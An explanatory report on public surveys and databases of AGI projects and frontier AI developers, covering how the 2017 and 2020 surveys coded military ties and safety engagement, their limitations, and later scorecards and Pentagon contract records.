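# Public databases of advanced AI projects and their links to military and defence funding

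## What these databases are and why people compile them

Several research institutes, campaign groups and news outlets keep public records of who is building advanced AI, what each developer does about safety, and what ties each has to armed forces. They work mostly from public material that takes patience to find, such as company websites, research papers and press releases, but some of the records rely on documents obtained through lawsuits.

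*2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) found military connections at 9 of the 72 projects then trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI able to reason across a wide range of domains. That figure seems hard to reconcile with more recent agreements between leading developers and the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War). In July 2025, the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with four of them (Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI). Actual payments can be well below that maximum.

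The field changed between the two counts. Anthropic and xAI did not exist in 2020, and OpenAI's usage policy ruled out military work until January 2024. The two figures also count different things. The survey included dozens of small university and start-up projects and recorded a military tie only where public sources showed one, which was the case for 9 of 72. The four agreements are deals that the buyer chose to announce.

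### The kinds of record

The records differ mainly in where their makers get the information.

- Project surveys attempt to list every active AGI project and describe each by the same attributes, as Baum (2017), in *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, did first and Fitzgerald and colleagues did again three years later, both for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a research group.
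- Scorecards grade developers on their safety practices, and a current example is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts mark nine companies.
- Company entries on military work are dated lists of a developer's defence deals, policy changes and public statements, which the Future of Life Institute added to its Index in 2026.
- Contract documents are the agreements themselves, and The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on a set that the news outlet won through a freedom of information lawsuit.
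- Public spending data show what governments set aside for military AI, the subject of Konaev, Chahal and colleagues (2020), in *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI*, a budget study from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University.
- Company data cover revenue, funding, staff and computing power, which Epoch AI, a research group, collects for developers near the frontier.

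Some of these compilers have a stake in the subject. The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit whose stated goal is to reduce large-scale risks from technology, and The Intercept is suing OpenAI over the use of its articles to train ChatGPT. These interests are a reason for caution about the compilers' grades and choice of words, but little reason to doubt the underlying documents, which readers can often check for themselves.

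### Terms

Most AI does one kind of task. Fitzgerald and colleagues give the example of Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov at chess but could do almost nothing else. An AGI would handle many kinds of problem, much as a person does. The surveys count a project if its members are trying to build AGI, or something researchers regard as AGI, however far off success may be.

A frontier developer is a company that builds general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. The category has no clear boundary. CDAO used the phrase "frontier AI companies" for the four US firms in its announcement. Epoch AI's dataset covered seven companies in September 2025, and its guide, *AI Companies Documentation* (You, Croxton and colleagues, 2025), acknowledges that there were no formal criteria for choosing them. The Future of Life Institute chose nine, based on a public leaderboard of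 models, evidence of continued investment and a wish to cover North America, Europe and Asia. It kept DeepSeek, a Chinese company, even though DeepSeek had no top-ten model at the time. A claim such as "most frontier developers do defence work" may therefore hold for one of these lists and be doubtful for another.

Coding, in the social-science sense, means using written rules to sort projects into fixed categories based on text about them. Under the rules of the 2020 survey, for example, a project has military connections if one of its research papers thanks the US Office of Naval Research for a grant, even if the navy has no use in mind for the work. Fitzgerald and colleagues made the category that broad on purpose, and they warn that another researcher could code some projects differently from the same material.

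### Absent ties and unrecorded ties

The survey's rules allow three answers on military connections: yes, no and unspecified. A project gets a "yes" if it is part of a military organisation, receives military money or works with a military in some other way. A "no" requires positive evidence, normally a statement by the project that it does not collaborate with militaries. "Unspecified" means that the authors looked but could not tell.

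Of the 72 projects, 9 were classified as having military connections, 2 as having none and 61 as unspecified. The two classified as having none were AERA, a Reykjavik University project that openly rejects military connections, and the Human Brain Project, a European consortium whose EU funding restricted it to civil purposes.

The true number of projects with military ties in 2020 could therefore have been anything from 9 to 70. Fitzgerald and colleagues think that many of the 61 probably had none, because they did not work on military applications and were not based at institutions that tend to have such ties, such as US universities. This guess is reasonable for a tiny start-up but weaker for better-known projects such as OpenAI and Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, which were both among the 61.

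DeepMind's military links are hard to classify. Google, which bought DeepMind in 2014, worked on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, in 2017 and 2018. But according to the Future of Life Institute, the terms of the purchase barred military use of DeepMind's technology. "Unspecified" is a defensible code for these links, but it omits both facts.

Compilers treat missing information differently. For safety, Fitzgerald and colleagues also have an "unspecified" code, but their overview chart uses "not engaged" for both projects with no public safety activity and projects that openly dismiss safety concerns. On a scorecard, a company that discloses nothing still gets a grade, probably a low one. Anyone who carries a result from one record to another needs to check which rule the compilers used.

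A recorded tie may be disputed. The Future of Life Institute marks some entries for the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud as "alleged" because they rest on US government accusations that the companies deny.

### What outsiders cannot easily see

The records try to capture safety work, defence ties and funding, and each is hard to observe for its own reasons.

Companies choose what to disclose about their safety work. In April 2026, the Future of Life Institute sent a 35-question survey to the nine companies it assesses and got answers from five: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai. The institute concedes that it has trouble telling poor transparency from poor practice. It also cannot verify what companies report, so it has to assume that their official accounts are true. Companies rarely reveal, for example, what they spend on protecting model weights (the files that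 hold a trained model) from theft, so the institute does not grade that spending and looks instead at how companies assess cybersecurity risks.

Defence ties have the added problem of secrecy, because governments classify military work and companies treat contract terms as confidential business information. The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages on the July 2025 agreements and their later amendments, many of them heavily redacted. The government blacked out descriptions of the new products that the amendments added for the companies to deliver, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality.

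More of the work has since moved onto classified networks. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026) covers a round of agreements in May 2026, in addition to one with Google. Outsiders learn from such announcements that a tie exists, but very little about what the military does with the software. The developer may not know either. The Intercept recounts that when Bloomberg asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether the company's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know.

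A good deal of military research funding goes to university groups, from bodies such as the Office of Naval Research and DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research. This money is hard to trace because the only public sign of it may be a line of thanks at the end of a paper, so Fitzgerald and colleagues searched the acknowledgements sections of recent publications. Most of the military ties they found were university grants of this kind, which mainly supported basic research. Such a grant is good evidence of a relationship with the military, but fairly weak evidence of military intent.

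Private companies need not publish full accounts, so Epoch AI's staff rely on company disclosures, remarks by executives and press reports, some of which come from unnamed insiders. They label each figure "confident", "likely" or "uncertain" according to the quality of the source. They list OpenAI's 2022 revenue of $28 million as "likely", for instance, because the figure comes from a press report. Blank fields are ambiguous, as "unspecified" is in the surveys. Only 3 of the 30 funding rounds in the September 2025 data had an entry for debt, and an outsider cannot tell from a blank alone whether a company borrowed nothing or nobody reported the loan.

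### Why people compile the records

One use of these databases is to judge whether developers are racing. If several of them compete to finish first, each has a motive to skimp on safety, and the motive may be stronger if states want the technology for military advantage. Whether this happens in practice depends on how many developers there are, how similar they are in size, whether they cooperate, and whether armed forces pay them. Fitzgerald and colleagues included several attributes in their database to help answer these questions, because they thought earlier writing on AGI had little basis in what developers were doing.

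According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development in 2026, but only if well-resourced competitors in several countries stopped at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. Checking that condition would require a list of the developers that would have to stop.

A list that gives locations also helps show which governments could regulate the work. The 72 projects of 2020 had a presence in 37 countries, but almost half were based in the United States, and most of the others were in allied countries. Baum had seen a similar pattern in 2017 and argued that it could simplify policymaking. Open-source code makes policymaking harder, since people anywhere can download it and build on it.

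The type of institution also matters. A university review board can oversee an academic project, while a corporate project calls for regulation or better corporate governance. These uses explain why the survey aimed to include every project, not only the famous ones, because a rule or treaty that leaves out a country with an active developer would not cover that developer.

Dated records also let people check companies' promises, which is hard when companies can edit the web pages where they made them. OpenAI removed "military and warfare" from its list of prohibited uses in January 2024 without drawing attention to the change. Google deleted its pledge not to pursue AI for weapons in February 2025, but explained why in a blog post. The Future of Life Institute lists both dates alongside the defence deals that came before and after, and links to an archived copy of Google's original wording.

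The institute found in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped commitments to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Axios inferred in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

In its two-page summary, the Future of Life Institute describes the Index's aim as "creating reputational pressure" on companies whose commercial incentives may favour profit over safety. The evidence that this works is mixed so far. Between the December 2025 and July 2026 editions, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh and, for the first time since the first edition, did not return the institute's survey. It would be hard to show that the grades caused either change.

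Employees are another audience, and they have acted on information about defence work before. In 2018 more than 3,000 Google workers signed a letter against Project Maven, and Google decided not to renew the contract. A letter from about 600 Google employees in April 2026 did not have the same effect. Within days, news outlets reported that the Pentagon would use Google's Gemini models on classified networks. Such protests may not represent the whole workforce, a question that CSET's *Cool Projects or Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine* examines.

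Voters have a clearer claim to this information because they pay for the contracts. Vivian Dong of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which helped with the lawsuit over the contract documents, told The Intercept that the public "deserves insight into how and under what constraints" the Pentagon uses the technology. Data on company finances has a broader readership. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* (2025) names researchers, policymakers and the public as the intended users, but figures on revenue, funding and valuation are also useful to investors.

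## How the surveys of AGI projects were compiled

The two surveys from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute used much the same method. The researchers searched public sources for anyone trying to build AGI, read what they could find about each project, and coded it on seven attributes. This requires no special access, so an outsider could repeat it in a few months. The institute's *November Newsletter* described the first survey, which ran to 99 pages, as "several months of careful work". For the second, Fitzgerald and colleagues collected most of their data between June and September 2020, with help from four research assistants.

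### Finding the projects

AGI researchers have their own journal and conference series, so much of the early search for projects consisted of reading publications. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects* (Baum 2017) identified 45 projects. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's web summary of the paper, which has the same title, lists the sources: 11 technical survey papers, eight years of the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*, seven years of conference proceedings and two online lists of AGI projects. Baum also ran keyword searches on Google and Google Scholar, drew on prior knowledge of the field, and followed up the literature and web pages found in these ways. The 11 survey papers compare AGI designs and discuss only selected examples, but they are a good source of project names.

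Fitzgerald and colleagues used these methods again, reading the journal issues and proceedings from 2018 to 2020. They also searched Crunchbase, a database of companies, and GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and followed up tips from readers of the first survey. Before publishing the 2020 report, they sent a draft to selected colleagues and asked what was missing.

A project counted as active if it had produced a visible update between 2015 and 2017 for the first survey, or between 2018 and 2020 for the second. A paper, a blog post or a change to the website was enough. The update did not have to show technical progress, because a project might be doing research in private. The authors dated the websites using the Internet Archive, which keeps old copies of web pages.

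The test for inclusion is broad. The 2020 list includes Uber AI Labs, which Uber had shut down that year, and Brain2Bot, a Nevada start-up that ran from about 2015 to 2019. The survey describes its total of 72 projects as a lower bound because it probably missed some. But the total covers three years, so fewer projects may have been active in any one month.

Compiling the survey also meant deciding which candidates were really trying to build AGI. The survey lists 69 "other notable projects" separately, including defunct ones, brain research with no AGI aim, makers of specialised chips, and groups that work only on AGI safety. A separate appendix lists another 39 that claimed a focus on AGI but showed little or no work on it. Many were GitHub pages tagged "AGI", and one was a program that plays checkers. The survey suggests that some of these projects may have used the term to attract attention.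 Keyword searches in a repeat of the survey would probably return many similar projects.

### The seven attributes

| Attribute | Possible codes | Points of method |
|---|---|---|
| Type of institution | Academic, government, nonprofit, private corporation, public corporation, none | A public corporation is one that issues public stock; a few projects have two codes |
| Open-source code | Yes, restricted, no | "Restricted" means available on request; only AGI-related code counts |
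| Military connections | Yes, no, unspecified | Any tie counts, including ties unrelated to AGI |
| Nationality | One lead country, any number of partner countries | The lead country is where the project's leadership sits |
| Stated goals | Animal welfare, ecocentrism (benefit to ecosystems), humanitarianism, intellectualism (advancing knowledge), profit, transhumanism (benefit to advanced beings, perhaps including the AGI), unspecified | Only explicit statements by the project or its team count; a project can have several goals |
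| Engagement on safety | Active, moderate, dismissive, unspecified | One code per project |
| Size | Five steps, from small (about 5 or fewer full-time staff) to large (about 50 or more) | Funding, publications and outside collaborators can move a project up or down |

The authors looked for military connections by running keyword searches on each project's website and the wider web, and by reading the acknowledgements in its recent papers. Any connection counted as a "yes", so one paper could be enough. For example, the Research Center for Brain-Inspired Intelligence in Beijing got a "yes" because its researchers had written a paper with China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences. Its entry lists no partner institutions because the authors generally did not treat joint papers as partnerships.

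In practice, a parent company's military ties did not count towards a project's coding. Uber worked with the US Army Research Lab on a flying taxi service, but the survey found no military contracts at Uber AI Labs and coded the lab "unspecified". This is reasonable if the aim is to describe the project, but it makes military ties at large companies easy to miss.

It is less clear how old a tie could be and still count. The survey coded LIDA, a University of Memphis project, as "yes" because the US Navy had funded and used an earlier project, IDA, which helped assign sailors to jobs. The Robot Brain Project began while its founder worked at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, but the survey coded it "unspecified" because the link seemed inactive. Either decision is defensible, but the written rules do not explain the difference.

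Baum coded a project's military connections as "no" if the project said that it did not work with militaries, or if he could check the entire project and found no connections. In 2020, Fitzgerald and colleagues dropped the second criterion because whole projects were too difficult to check. Animats, a small project led from Sweden, therefore moved from "no" to "unspecified", although its relations with militaries had not changed.

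The authors also coded each project's engagement on safety. "Active" means the project makes dedicated efforts to address AGI safety, "moderate" means it acknowledges safety issues but has no dedicated effort, and "dismissive" means it argues that the concerns are wrong or misguided. If the authors could not tell, they coded the project "unspecified".

Some projects fit two descriptions and were given the more engaged one. Susaro, a small company, was classed as "active" because its website promised an unprecedented degree of built-in safety, even though its leader, Richard Loosemore, wrote that a whole class of AGI doomsday scenarios was "extremely implausible". The number of "dismissive" projects therefore understates how many people in the field reject common worries about AGI.

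### One project through both rules

Leabra is an academic project that models how the brain's neural activity produces thought. Its leader, Randall O'Reilly, moved it from the University of Colorado Boulder to the University of California, Davis.

Leabra's military code is "yes" because the group's own web pages report funding from the US Office of Naval Research and the Army Research Lab. Its stated goal is purely intellectual, but this does not affect the code.

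The safety code takes more judgement. The evidence is a 2017 paper with "some initial ideas to make neuromorphic AGI safer", where "neuromorphic" means modelled on the structure of the brain. Baum overlooked this paper and coded Leabra "unspecified". Fitzgerald and colleagues corrected the oversight inconsistently, coding Leabra "active" in its entry but writing in the introduction to the same appendix that the 2017 code should have been "moderate".

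Under the written rule, the code depends on whether one paper of initial ideas counts as a dedicated effort. "Active" is probably closer to the survey's usual practice, since AERA, an Icelandic project, received that code because its group had written about safety during AGI self-improvement. The survey's total of 18 active projects also includes Leabra. One project hardly affects the results, but a reader who repeats the exercise will often meet such borderline cases.

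### How the search changed the list

Of Baum's 45 projects, 33 were still active in 2020. Fitzgerald and colleagues added 39 others, bringing the total to 72. Most of the increase over three years came from sources that Baum had not used, which supplied 26 of the added projects: 14 from Crunchbase, 11 from GitHub and 1 from a reader. Without these sources, the 2020 total would have been 46.

The list for 2017 was rebuilt to separate the effect of better searching from real change in the number of projects. Of the 39 additions, 24 had already been active in 2017, as had BasicAI, a one-person project that had since stopped. This brings the 2017 total to at least 70. Between the two years, 13 projects became inactive and 15 appeared, a net gain of two.

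They also re-coded Baum's original projects under the 2020 rules, which makes three sets of figures comparable:

| | Baum's 2017 projects, re-coded | 2017 with the wider search | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All projects | 45 | 70 | 72 |
| Private corporations | 11 | 32 | 39 |
| Academic institutions | 20 | 21 | 15 |
| Code openly available | 25 | 32 | 33 |
| Humanitarian goals | 19 | 33 | 38 |

The number of AGI projects in private corporations more than triples between the first and last columns, mostly because of the wider search, which added 21 of the 28 extra projects. This is expected because the search added Crunchbase, a database of companies, and all 14 projects found through it were private corporations. The fall in academic projects, from 21 to 15, is a real change, which the survey attributes mainly to project leaders retiring or moving to other work.

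Even the rebuilt comparison is slightly uneven. Six of the 70 projects had no public website until after 2017, although their sites or other sources gave earlier starting dates, so no survey done in 2017 could have found them. Some may have been in "stealth mode", deliberately keeping quiet while they developed their technology. The authors estimate that about six more projects were similarly hidden in 2020.

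Without the six, there were 64 visible projects in 2017 and 72 in 2020, so the net growth may have been closer to eight than two. I would not put much weight on either growth figure, because start-ups' founding dates can be unreliable.

 The entry for New Sapience, a US company, gives two, 2005 and 2014, from different sources.

Nearly all the additions were also small projects, which suggests that Baum had already found most of the larger ones.

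### How much depends on the coder

Fitzgerald and colleagues developed some of their categories while reading the data, so their interpretation shaped the results. Readers can check that interpretation in the appendices, where each entry gives its sources and often the reasons for the project's classification.

The re-coding of the 2017 survey gives a rough idea of how stable the codes are. The authors changed 46 data points, attributing 22 changes to the projects themselves, 18 to new rules and 6 to errors or oversights in the first survey. Six corrections is a small number for 45 projects with seven attributes each. However, Baum was an author of both surveys, so he was partly checking his own work, and the report does not measure how often two people coding separately would agree.

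Cognitive Science & Solutions, a small US company, is rated "active" on safety because it described its AI as trustworthy, explainable, reliable and repeatable. Brain Simulator II is rated only "moderate", although its creator, Charles Simon, wrote a book with a whole chapter on the threats from AGI. A second coder could easily have swapped the two ratings, so a combined count of "active" and "moderate" projects is probably more dependable than either count alone.

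The rule on stated goals requires an explicit statement, which makes coding more consistent but can give odd results. Only 3 projects stated profit as a goal, although 45 were at for-profit corporations. The authors think the real number of projects with a profit goal is probably higher.

### The deep learning exclusion

Deep learning, the technique behind today's chatbots, trains large neural networks on data. Fitzgerald and colleagues left out projects that worked only on deep learning or related techniques, unless those projects explicitly said they were trying to build AGI. There were too many deep learning projects to examine one by one, and they thought including them would show only that a lot of people work on deep learning. Researchers also disagreed about whether the technique could lead to AGI.

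Inclusion therefore depends on how a project describes itself. OpenAI and DeepMind qualified because they said they were working towards general AI. Google Brain's researchers had worked with DeepMind on AGI, but the compilers excluded Google Brain because they judged that it focused on narrow AI.

The exclusion was understandable in 2020, but it now looks like the survey's most serious limitation, since the leading general-purpose models all rely on deep learning. The survey included the caveat that if AGI could come from these techniques, the field would look "substantially different from the picture painted in this paper".

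The researchers searched carefully at seven large technology companies: Alibaba, Amazon, Apple, Intel, Salesforce, Sony and Twitter. They found no public sign of an AGI project at any of them. Apple's entry notes that the company has a reputation for secrecy and might be working on AGI.

When Fitzgerald and colleagues looked at Alibaba's DAMO Academy, they found only narrow AI. *China's Advanced AI Research*, a CSET study (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2022), reports that less than a year later, in June 2021, the academy announced a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training) and aimed to make it the world's leading AGI model. Alibaba may have changed its plans, or it may already have had the ambition without advertising it.

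Tencent's AI laboratory was a borderline case. It did not state an interest in AGI on its website, but the project was listed because Tencent had said that a game-playing program would help it advance towards AGI.

### Chinese projects and the language gap

The authors searched only in English. They used machine translation to read the pages of a Russian project and a Chinese one, but this couldn't help them find projects that their searches missed. Five of the 72 projects had China as their lead country, which is probably an undercount.

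Hannas and colleagues used Chinese-language sources to describe about 30 organisations. They chose institutions based on their professional standing, accomplishments, published research and declared intentions. Some of these, such as Baidu, Tencent and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, also appear in the 2020 survey.

Others look like omissions from the survey. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2018, aimed to build "strong artificial intelligence". The same year, Horizon Robotics, a Beijing chip company, opened a "General AI Lab" in California, whose job advertisements described its mission as building AGI. Neither is among the 72, though both existed during the survey's three-year window. Language may explain the academy's absence, but it is a weaker explanation for the absence of a laboratory in Silicon Valley.

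The Chinese catalogue fills only part of the gap because it counts different things. Hannas and colleagues reject the term "AGI" as too closely tied to human intelligence. They prefer "general AI", meaning AI that can work autonomously in new situations, whether or not it resembles a human mind. Their list therefore includes neuroscience institutes and laboratories that connect brains to computers, many of which would not qualify for the 2020 survey because they are not trying to build AGI. It also lists institutions, each of which may house several projects or none.

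The catalogue also does not use the same attributes. Hannas and colleagues leave the effect on Chinese military power to other studies, so nobody could simply add their 30 organisations to the table of military connections. A researcher combining the two sources would have to check each organisation for an AGI project, apply the activity test and code all seven attributes.

Hannas and colleagues say their list is not exhaustive and may miss important work, perhaps in a provincial laboratory. They propose a permanent monitoring system to keep the list current. Their study covers only China, so the same language problem remains for projects in Russia, Japan, South Korea and elsewhere.

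### Updates since 2020

The institute's web page for the survey by Fitzgerald and colleagues lists no later edition, so the 2020 figures appear to be its most recent. They are now old by the survey's own standard, because a 2026 edition would look for updates between 2024 and 2026 and drop any project with no updates since 2020.

A new edition would also need a different rule for deep learning. If the old rule were kept, inclusion would again depend on whether a company uses the term "AGI". If it were dropped, the survey would include far more projects than a small team could classify by hand. One compromise would be to include any developer whose models reach a set level of general capability, whatever the company calls its goal. That would add the large companies that the 2020 rule could miss, but it would exclude most of the small projects that made up the bulk of the 72.

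## What the surveys found about military links and safety work

In 2017 and 2020, most AGI projects were small companies or university groups, and most published too little for an outsider to tell whether they had military ties or did any safety work. The table gives Fitzgerald and colleagues' counts for the three sets of projects compared earlier. The counts changed very little between the second and third columns.

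| | Baum's 2017 projects, re-coded | 2017 with the wider search | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All projects | 45 | 70 | 72 |
| Military connections: yes | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Military connections: no | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Military connections: unspecified | 33 | 58 | 61 |
| Safety: active | 13 | 16 | 18 |
| Safety: moderate | 4 | 11 | 12 |
| Safety: dismissive | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Safety: unspecified | 26 | 39 | 38 |

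### The nine projects with military ties

| Project | Host | Tie |
|---|---|---|
| ACT-R | Carnegie Mellon University | Office of Naval Research funding; several US military laboratories among its listed collaborators |
| CLARION | Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute | Funding from the Office of Naval Research and the Army Research Institute |
| Leabra | University of California, Davis | Funding from the Office of Naval Research and the Army Research Lab |
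| LIDA | University of Memphis | Navy funding for, and use of, an earlier project |
| Sigma | University of Southern California | Funding from the Army, the Air Force Office of Scientific Research and the Office of Naval Research |
| Soar | University of Michigan and a spin-off company, SoarTech | SoarTech's customers included DARPA and Army, Navy and Air Force research laboratories |
| Cyc | Cycorp, a company in Austin, Texas | A $25 million contract to analyse terrorism for the US military |
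| China Brain Project | Chinese Academy of Sciences | Partnership with the Academy of Military Medical Sciences |
| Research Center for Brain-Inspired Intelligence | Chinese Academy of Sciences | A joint paper with the same military academy |

The six university projects all worked on cognitive architectures, which are computer models of how the parts of a mind, such as memory and reasoning, fit together. Their military funding mostly paid for basic science. The Office of Naval Research appears in five of the nine entries, more often than any other funder.

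Cyc and Soar did more applied work. Cyc, which began in 1984, combines a large store of common-sense knowledge with software that reasons from it. Cycorp sold its services to companies and government agencies. SoarTech advertised military applications heavily on its website. Fitzgerald and colleagues judged this work largely tactical, meaning that it improves what an army can already do.

The two Chinese projects have weaker military ties. Both study the brain, and one stated aim of the China Brain Project was to reduce the burden of brain disorders, so a medical academy is a natural partner even if it belongs to the military.

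Ten projects reportedly had military ties in 2017, but only nine are named. The missing one is almost certainly Cyc, since the later changes add up only if it is included. Three of the ten had become inactive by 2020: Icarus at Stanford University, SNePS at the State University of New York at Buffalo, and DSO-CA, which was part of Singapore's main defence research agency. The two Chinese projects acquired their ties after 2017. The reported decrease in military connections over the period amounts to one project, and it came from projects closing down, none of which had turned military money away.

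All nine projects with military ties in the 2020 survey were already on Baum's list. They made up 27% of the 33 projects that remained from that list, while the survey found no ties among the 39 projects it added. The added projects were mostly small companies and GitHub projects, and they may really have had no military ties. But small companies also publish fewer papers, so there are fewer acknowledgements where a grant might appear. Both explanations are probably partly right.

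The ties were also concentrated in American universities. In 2020, US universities led eight of the 72 projects, and six of those eight had military connections. The other two, NARS and ANSNA, were at Temple University in Philadelphia.

### How far the unspecified cases leave the answer open

In 2020, 9 of the 72 projects had known military ties, 2 were coded "no", and 61 were unspecified. The share with military ties could therefore have been anywhere from 12.5%, if none of the unspecified projects had them, to 97%, if all of them did.

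Leaving out the unspecified projects gives an even more misleading figure. Of the 11 projects with a definite code, 9 (82%) had military ties. But it was much easier to code a project "yes" than "no", so the 82% is not a useful estimate for the field.

If one in ten of the unspecified projects had a hidden military tie, the total number of projects with ties would be about 15, or 21%. If one in four did, it would be about 24, or a third.

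Some entries contain hints about a project's military links, even where those links are coded "unspecified". Microsoft, the parent of Microsoft Research AI, had a Military Affairs programme, but its connection to the laboratory was unclear. Intelligent Artifacts, a small American company, had partnered with Sikorsky, which makes military helicopters. Both founders of Cognitive Science & Solutions had served in the armed forces and had written about AGI as a possible military technology. Other hints suggested an absence of military links. A search of US procurement records found no defence contracts for Facebook, which ran a project called CommAI, and OpenCog, an open-source project, had expressed concern about military AGI. This evidence was too weak to settle how any of the projects should be coded, but it shows that "unspecified" covers very different situations.

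CSET's survey of AI professionals found that just over half had worked for an employer with Pentagon contracts, and about a quarter had worked directly on a Pentagon-funded project. This is only a loose outside check on the share of AGI projects with military ties, because the survey counted people and employers, most AI professionals do not work on AGI projects, and many of the 72 projects were outside the United States or had only one or two members. Still, if military ties were that common in the wider profession, the true share for AGI projects was probably above 12.5%. Between an eighth and a third seems a fair but rough guess.

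The equivalent range for safety is narrower. The 18 projects active on safety were 25% of all 72, and 53% of the 34 with an identifiable stance. If all 38 unspecified projects were also active, the share would be 56 of 72, or 78%.

The true figure was probably much closer to 25% than to 78%. Companies have little reason to hide safety work, which makes them look responsible, so a project's silence about safety is decent evidence that it did little. Silence about military funding is weaker evidence that there was none, at least for projects large enough to attract it, because a company might keep a defence contract quiet to follow secrecy rules or protect its reputation.

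Even 25% may be too high, because the standard for "active" was low. Cyc was coded "active" because a partner company promised on its website that the software would give logical justifications for each of its conclusions. FLOWERS, a French robotics project, was coded "active" for work on safety when robots and people interact. Without those two and Cognitive Science & Solutions, whose case was similarly weak, 15 projects would remain, or 21%. Some of the 15 had much stronger cases. GoodAI, a Czech company, reported a dedicated safety team, and DeepMind and OpenAI collaborated on long-term safety research.

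The 12 moderate projects were mostly companies whose founders had publicly acknowledged the risks. For instance, Peter Voss of AGi3 mentioned "risks and dangers" in an interview.

The leaders of three of the four dismissive projects thought the danger was not real. Jeff Hawkins, who led the brain-inspired project HTM, wrote that he did not see machine intelligence "posing any threat to humanity". Eray Özkural of Omega called the idea of AGI risk "comical", and Suzanne Gildert of Sanctuary AI said that more intelligence in the world would be a good thing. The team at the fourth project, Cerenaut Research, thought that talk of distant catastrophe drew attention away from harm that AI was already doing, so "dismissive" is a slightly unfair label for it.

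### The two clusters

Baum found in 2017 that the type of institution running a project, the project's goals and its attention to safety tended to go together. Academic projects mostly aimed to advance knowledge and were less likely to be active on safety than corporate projects, which more often said they aimed to benefit humanity. Fitzgerald and colleagues found the same two clusters in 2020.

The academic cluster is fairly small. Of the 15 projects at least partly in universities, 12 stated intellectual goals, and 7 of those 12 had no recorded engagement with safety. Four of the seven (ACT-R, CLARION, Sigma and Soar) had US military ties. The other three were Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project, two large brain-simulation efforts in Lausanne, and NiHA, a project in Pakistan.

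The corporate cluster had 15 members, including OpenAI, which was part company and part nonprofit. It also included DeepMind, GoodAI, the San Francisco company Vicarious and several much smaller firms. All of them stated humanitarian goals and were active or moderate on safety.

Was academia really the less careful place? It depends on where the line falls between engaged and not engaged:

| | Purely academic projects | Purely corporate projects |
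|---|---|---|
| Total | 13 | 42 |
| Active on safety | 4 (31%) | 9 (21%) |
| Active or moderate | 5 (38%) | 19 (45%) |

A slightly higher share of company projects than academic projects engaged with safety if acknowledging the risks counts as engagement, but a lower share did if only dedicated work counts. Neither gap means much, because there are only 13 academic projects and coding one of them differently would change their share by almost eight percentage points. The data do not support a strong claim that academic projects neglected safety more than companies did.

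The link between humanitarian goals and safety is firmer. Among the 45 projects based at least partly in companies, 15 of the 26 with humanitarian goals were engaged on safety, compared with 5 of the other 19. Part of this difference must come from the method, though. Both classifications depend on what a project publishes about the effects of AGI, and a founder who writes at length about curing disease or ending poverty is likely to mention the dangers too.

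Fitzgerald and colleagues also describe a third cluster, made up of small private companies that were not active on safety and had a mixture of goals. It gets less attention than the other two but may affect the totals more. Among the purely corporate projects, 23 had no recorded engagement with safety and 19 had some.

In these data, projects with military ties were no less likely to be active on safety. Three of the nine (Cyc, Leabra and LIDA) were active, or 33%, compared with 15 of the other 63, or 24%. The higher figure is not meaningful, because the codes for Cyc and Leabra were generous.

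### Was any military pursuing AGI?

Fitzgerald and colleagues concluded from public information that no military was pursuing AGI for major strategic purposes. Secret programmes were outside the scope of their work.

None of the nine projects found to have military ties was larger than "medium" (roughly 15 to 30 full-time staff), and most of the military money went to research on how minds work. A state that expected AGI to decide its wars would presumably spend more.

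DSO-CA, the Singaporean project, comes closest to being a counterexample because a defence agency ran it directly. But it apparently stopped when its leader left, which suggests it was not a strategic priority. Baum found the project by ordinary searching, so the method could detect open military research on AGI.

Eight of the nine projects stated intellectual goals, and the exception, Cyc, was the only one that was purely a company. The survey also infers from this that the projects and their hosts set the goals, not the military funders. This inference is weaker than it looks because the survey recorded only what project members said about their own aims. A funder's purpose would not have appeared in the data even if it was entirely military. Some critics of military science funding argue that the label "basic research" hides such purposes.

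The search was unlikely to catch some military efforts. A classified programme would not publish in the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* or register on Crunchbase, and an open one might not describe its work as AGI. The survey mentions two DARPA programmes, µBRAIN and CREATE, on brain-inspired computing and autonomous systems. Neither used the language of AGI, but the survey describes such work as a possible preliminary step towards it. The survey also left out deep learning projects with no declared AGI aim, so it could have missed a large military deep learning programme even if that programme was public.

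China is the hardest case. Fitzgerald and colleagues took the Chinese government's 2017 AI plan to be mainly about narrow AI, but CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research* reads it as an announcement of intent to build broadly capable AI. To test whether the intent was real, CSET examined scientific papers by Chinese authors, in Chinese and English, from 2018 to 2022. Most were about routine applications, but a significant body of work dealt with technologies that could lead to AGI. CSET concluded that China's claims to be working towards AGI were genuine.

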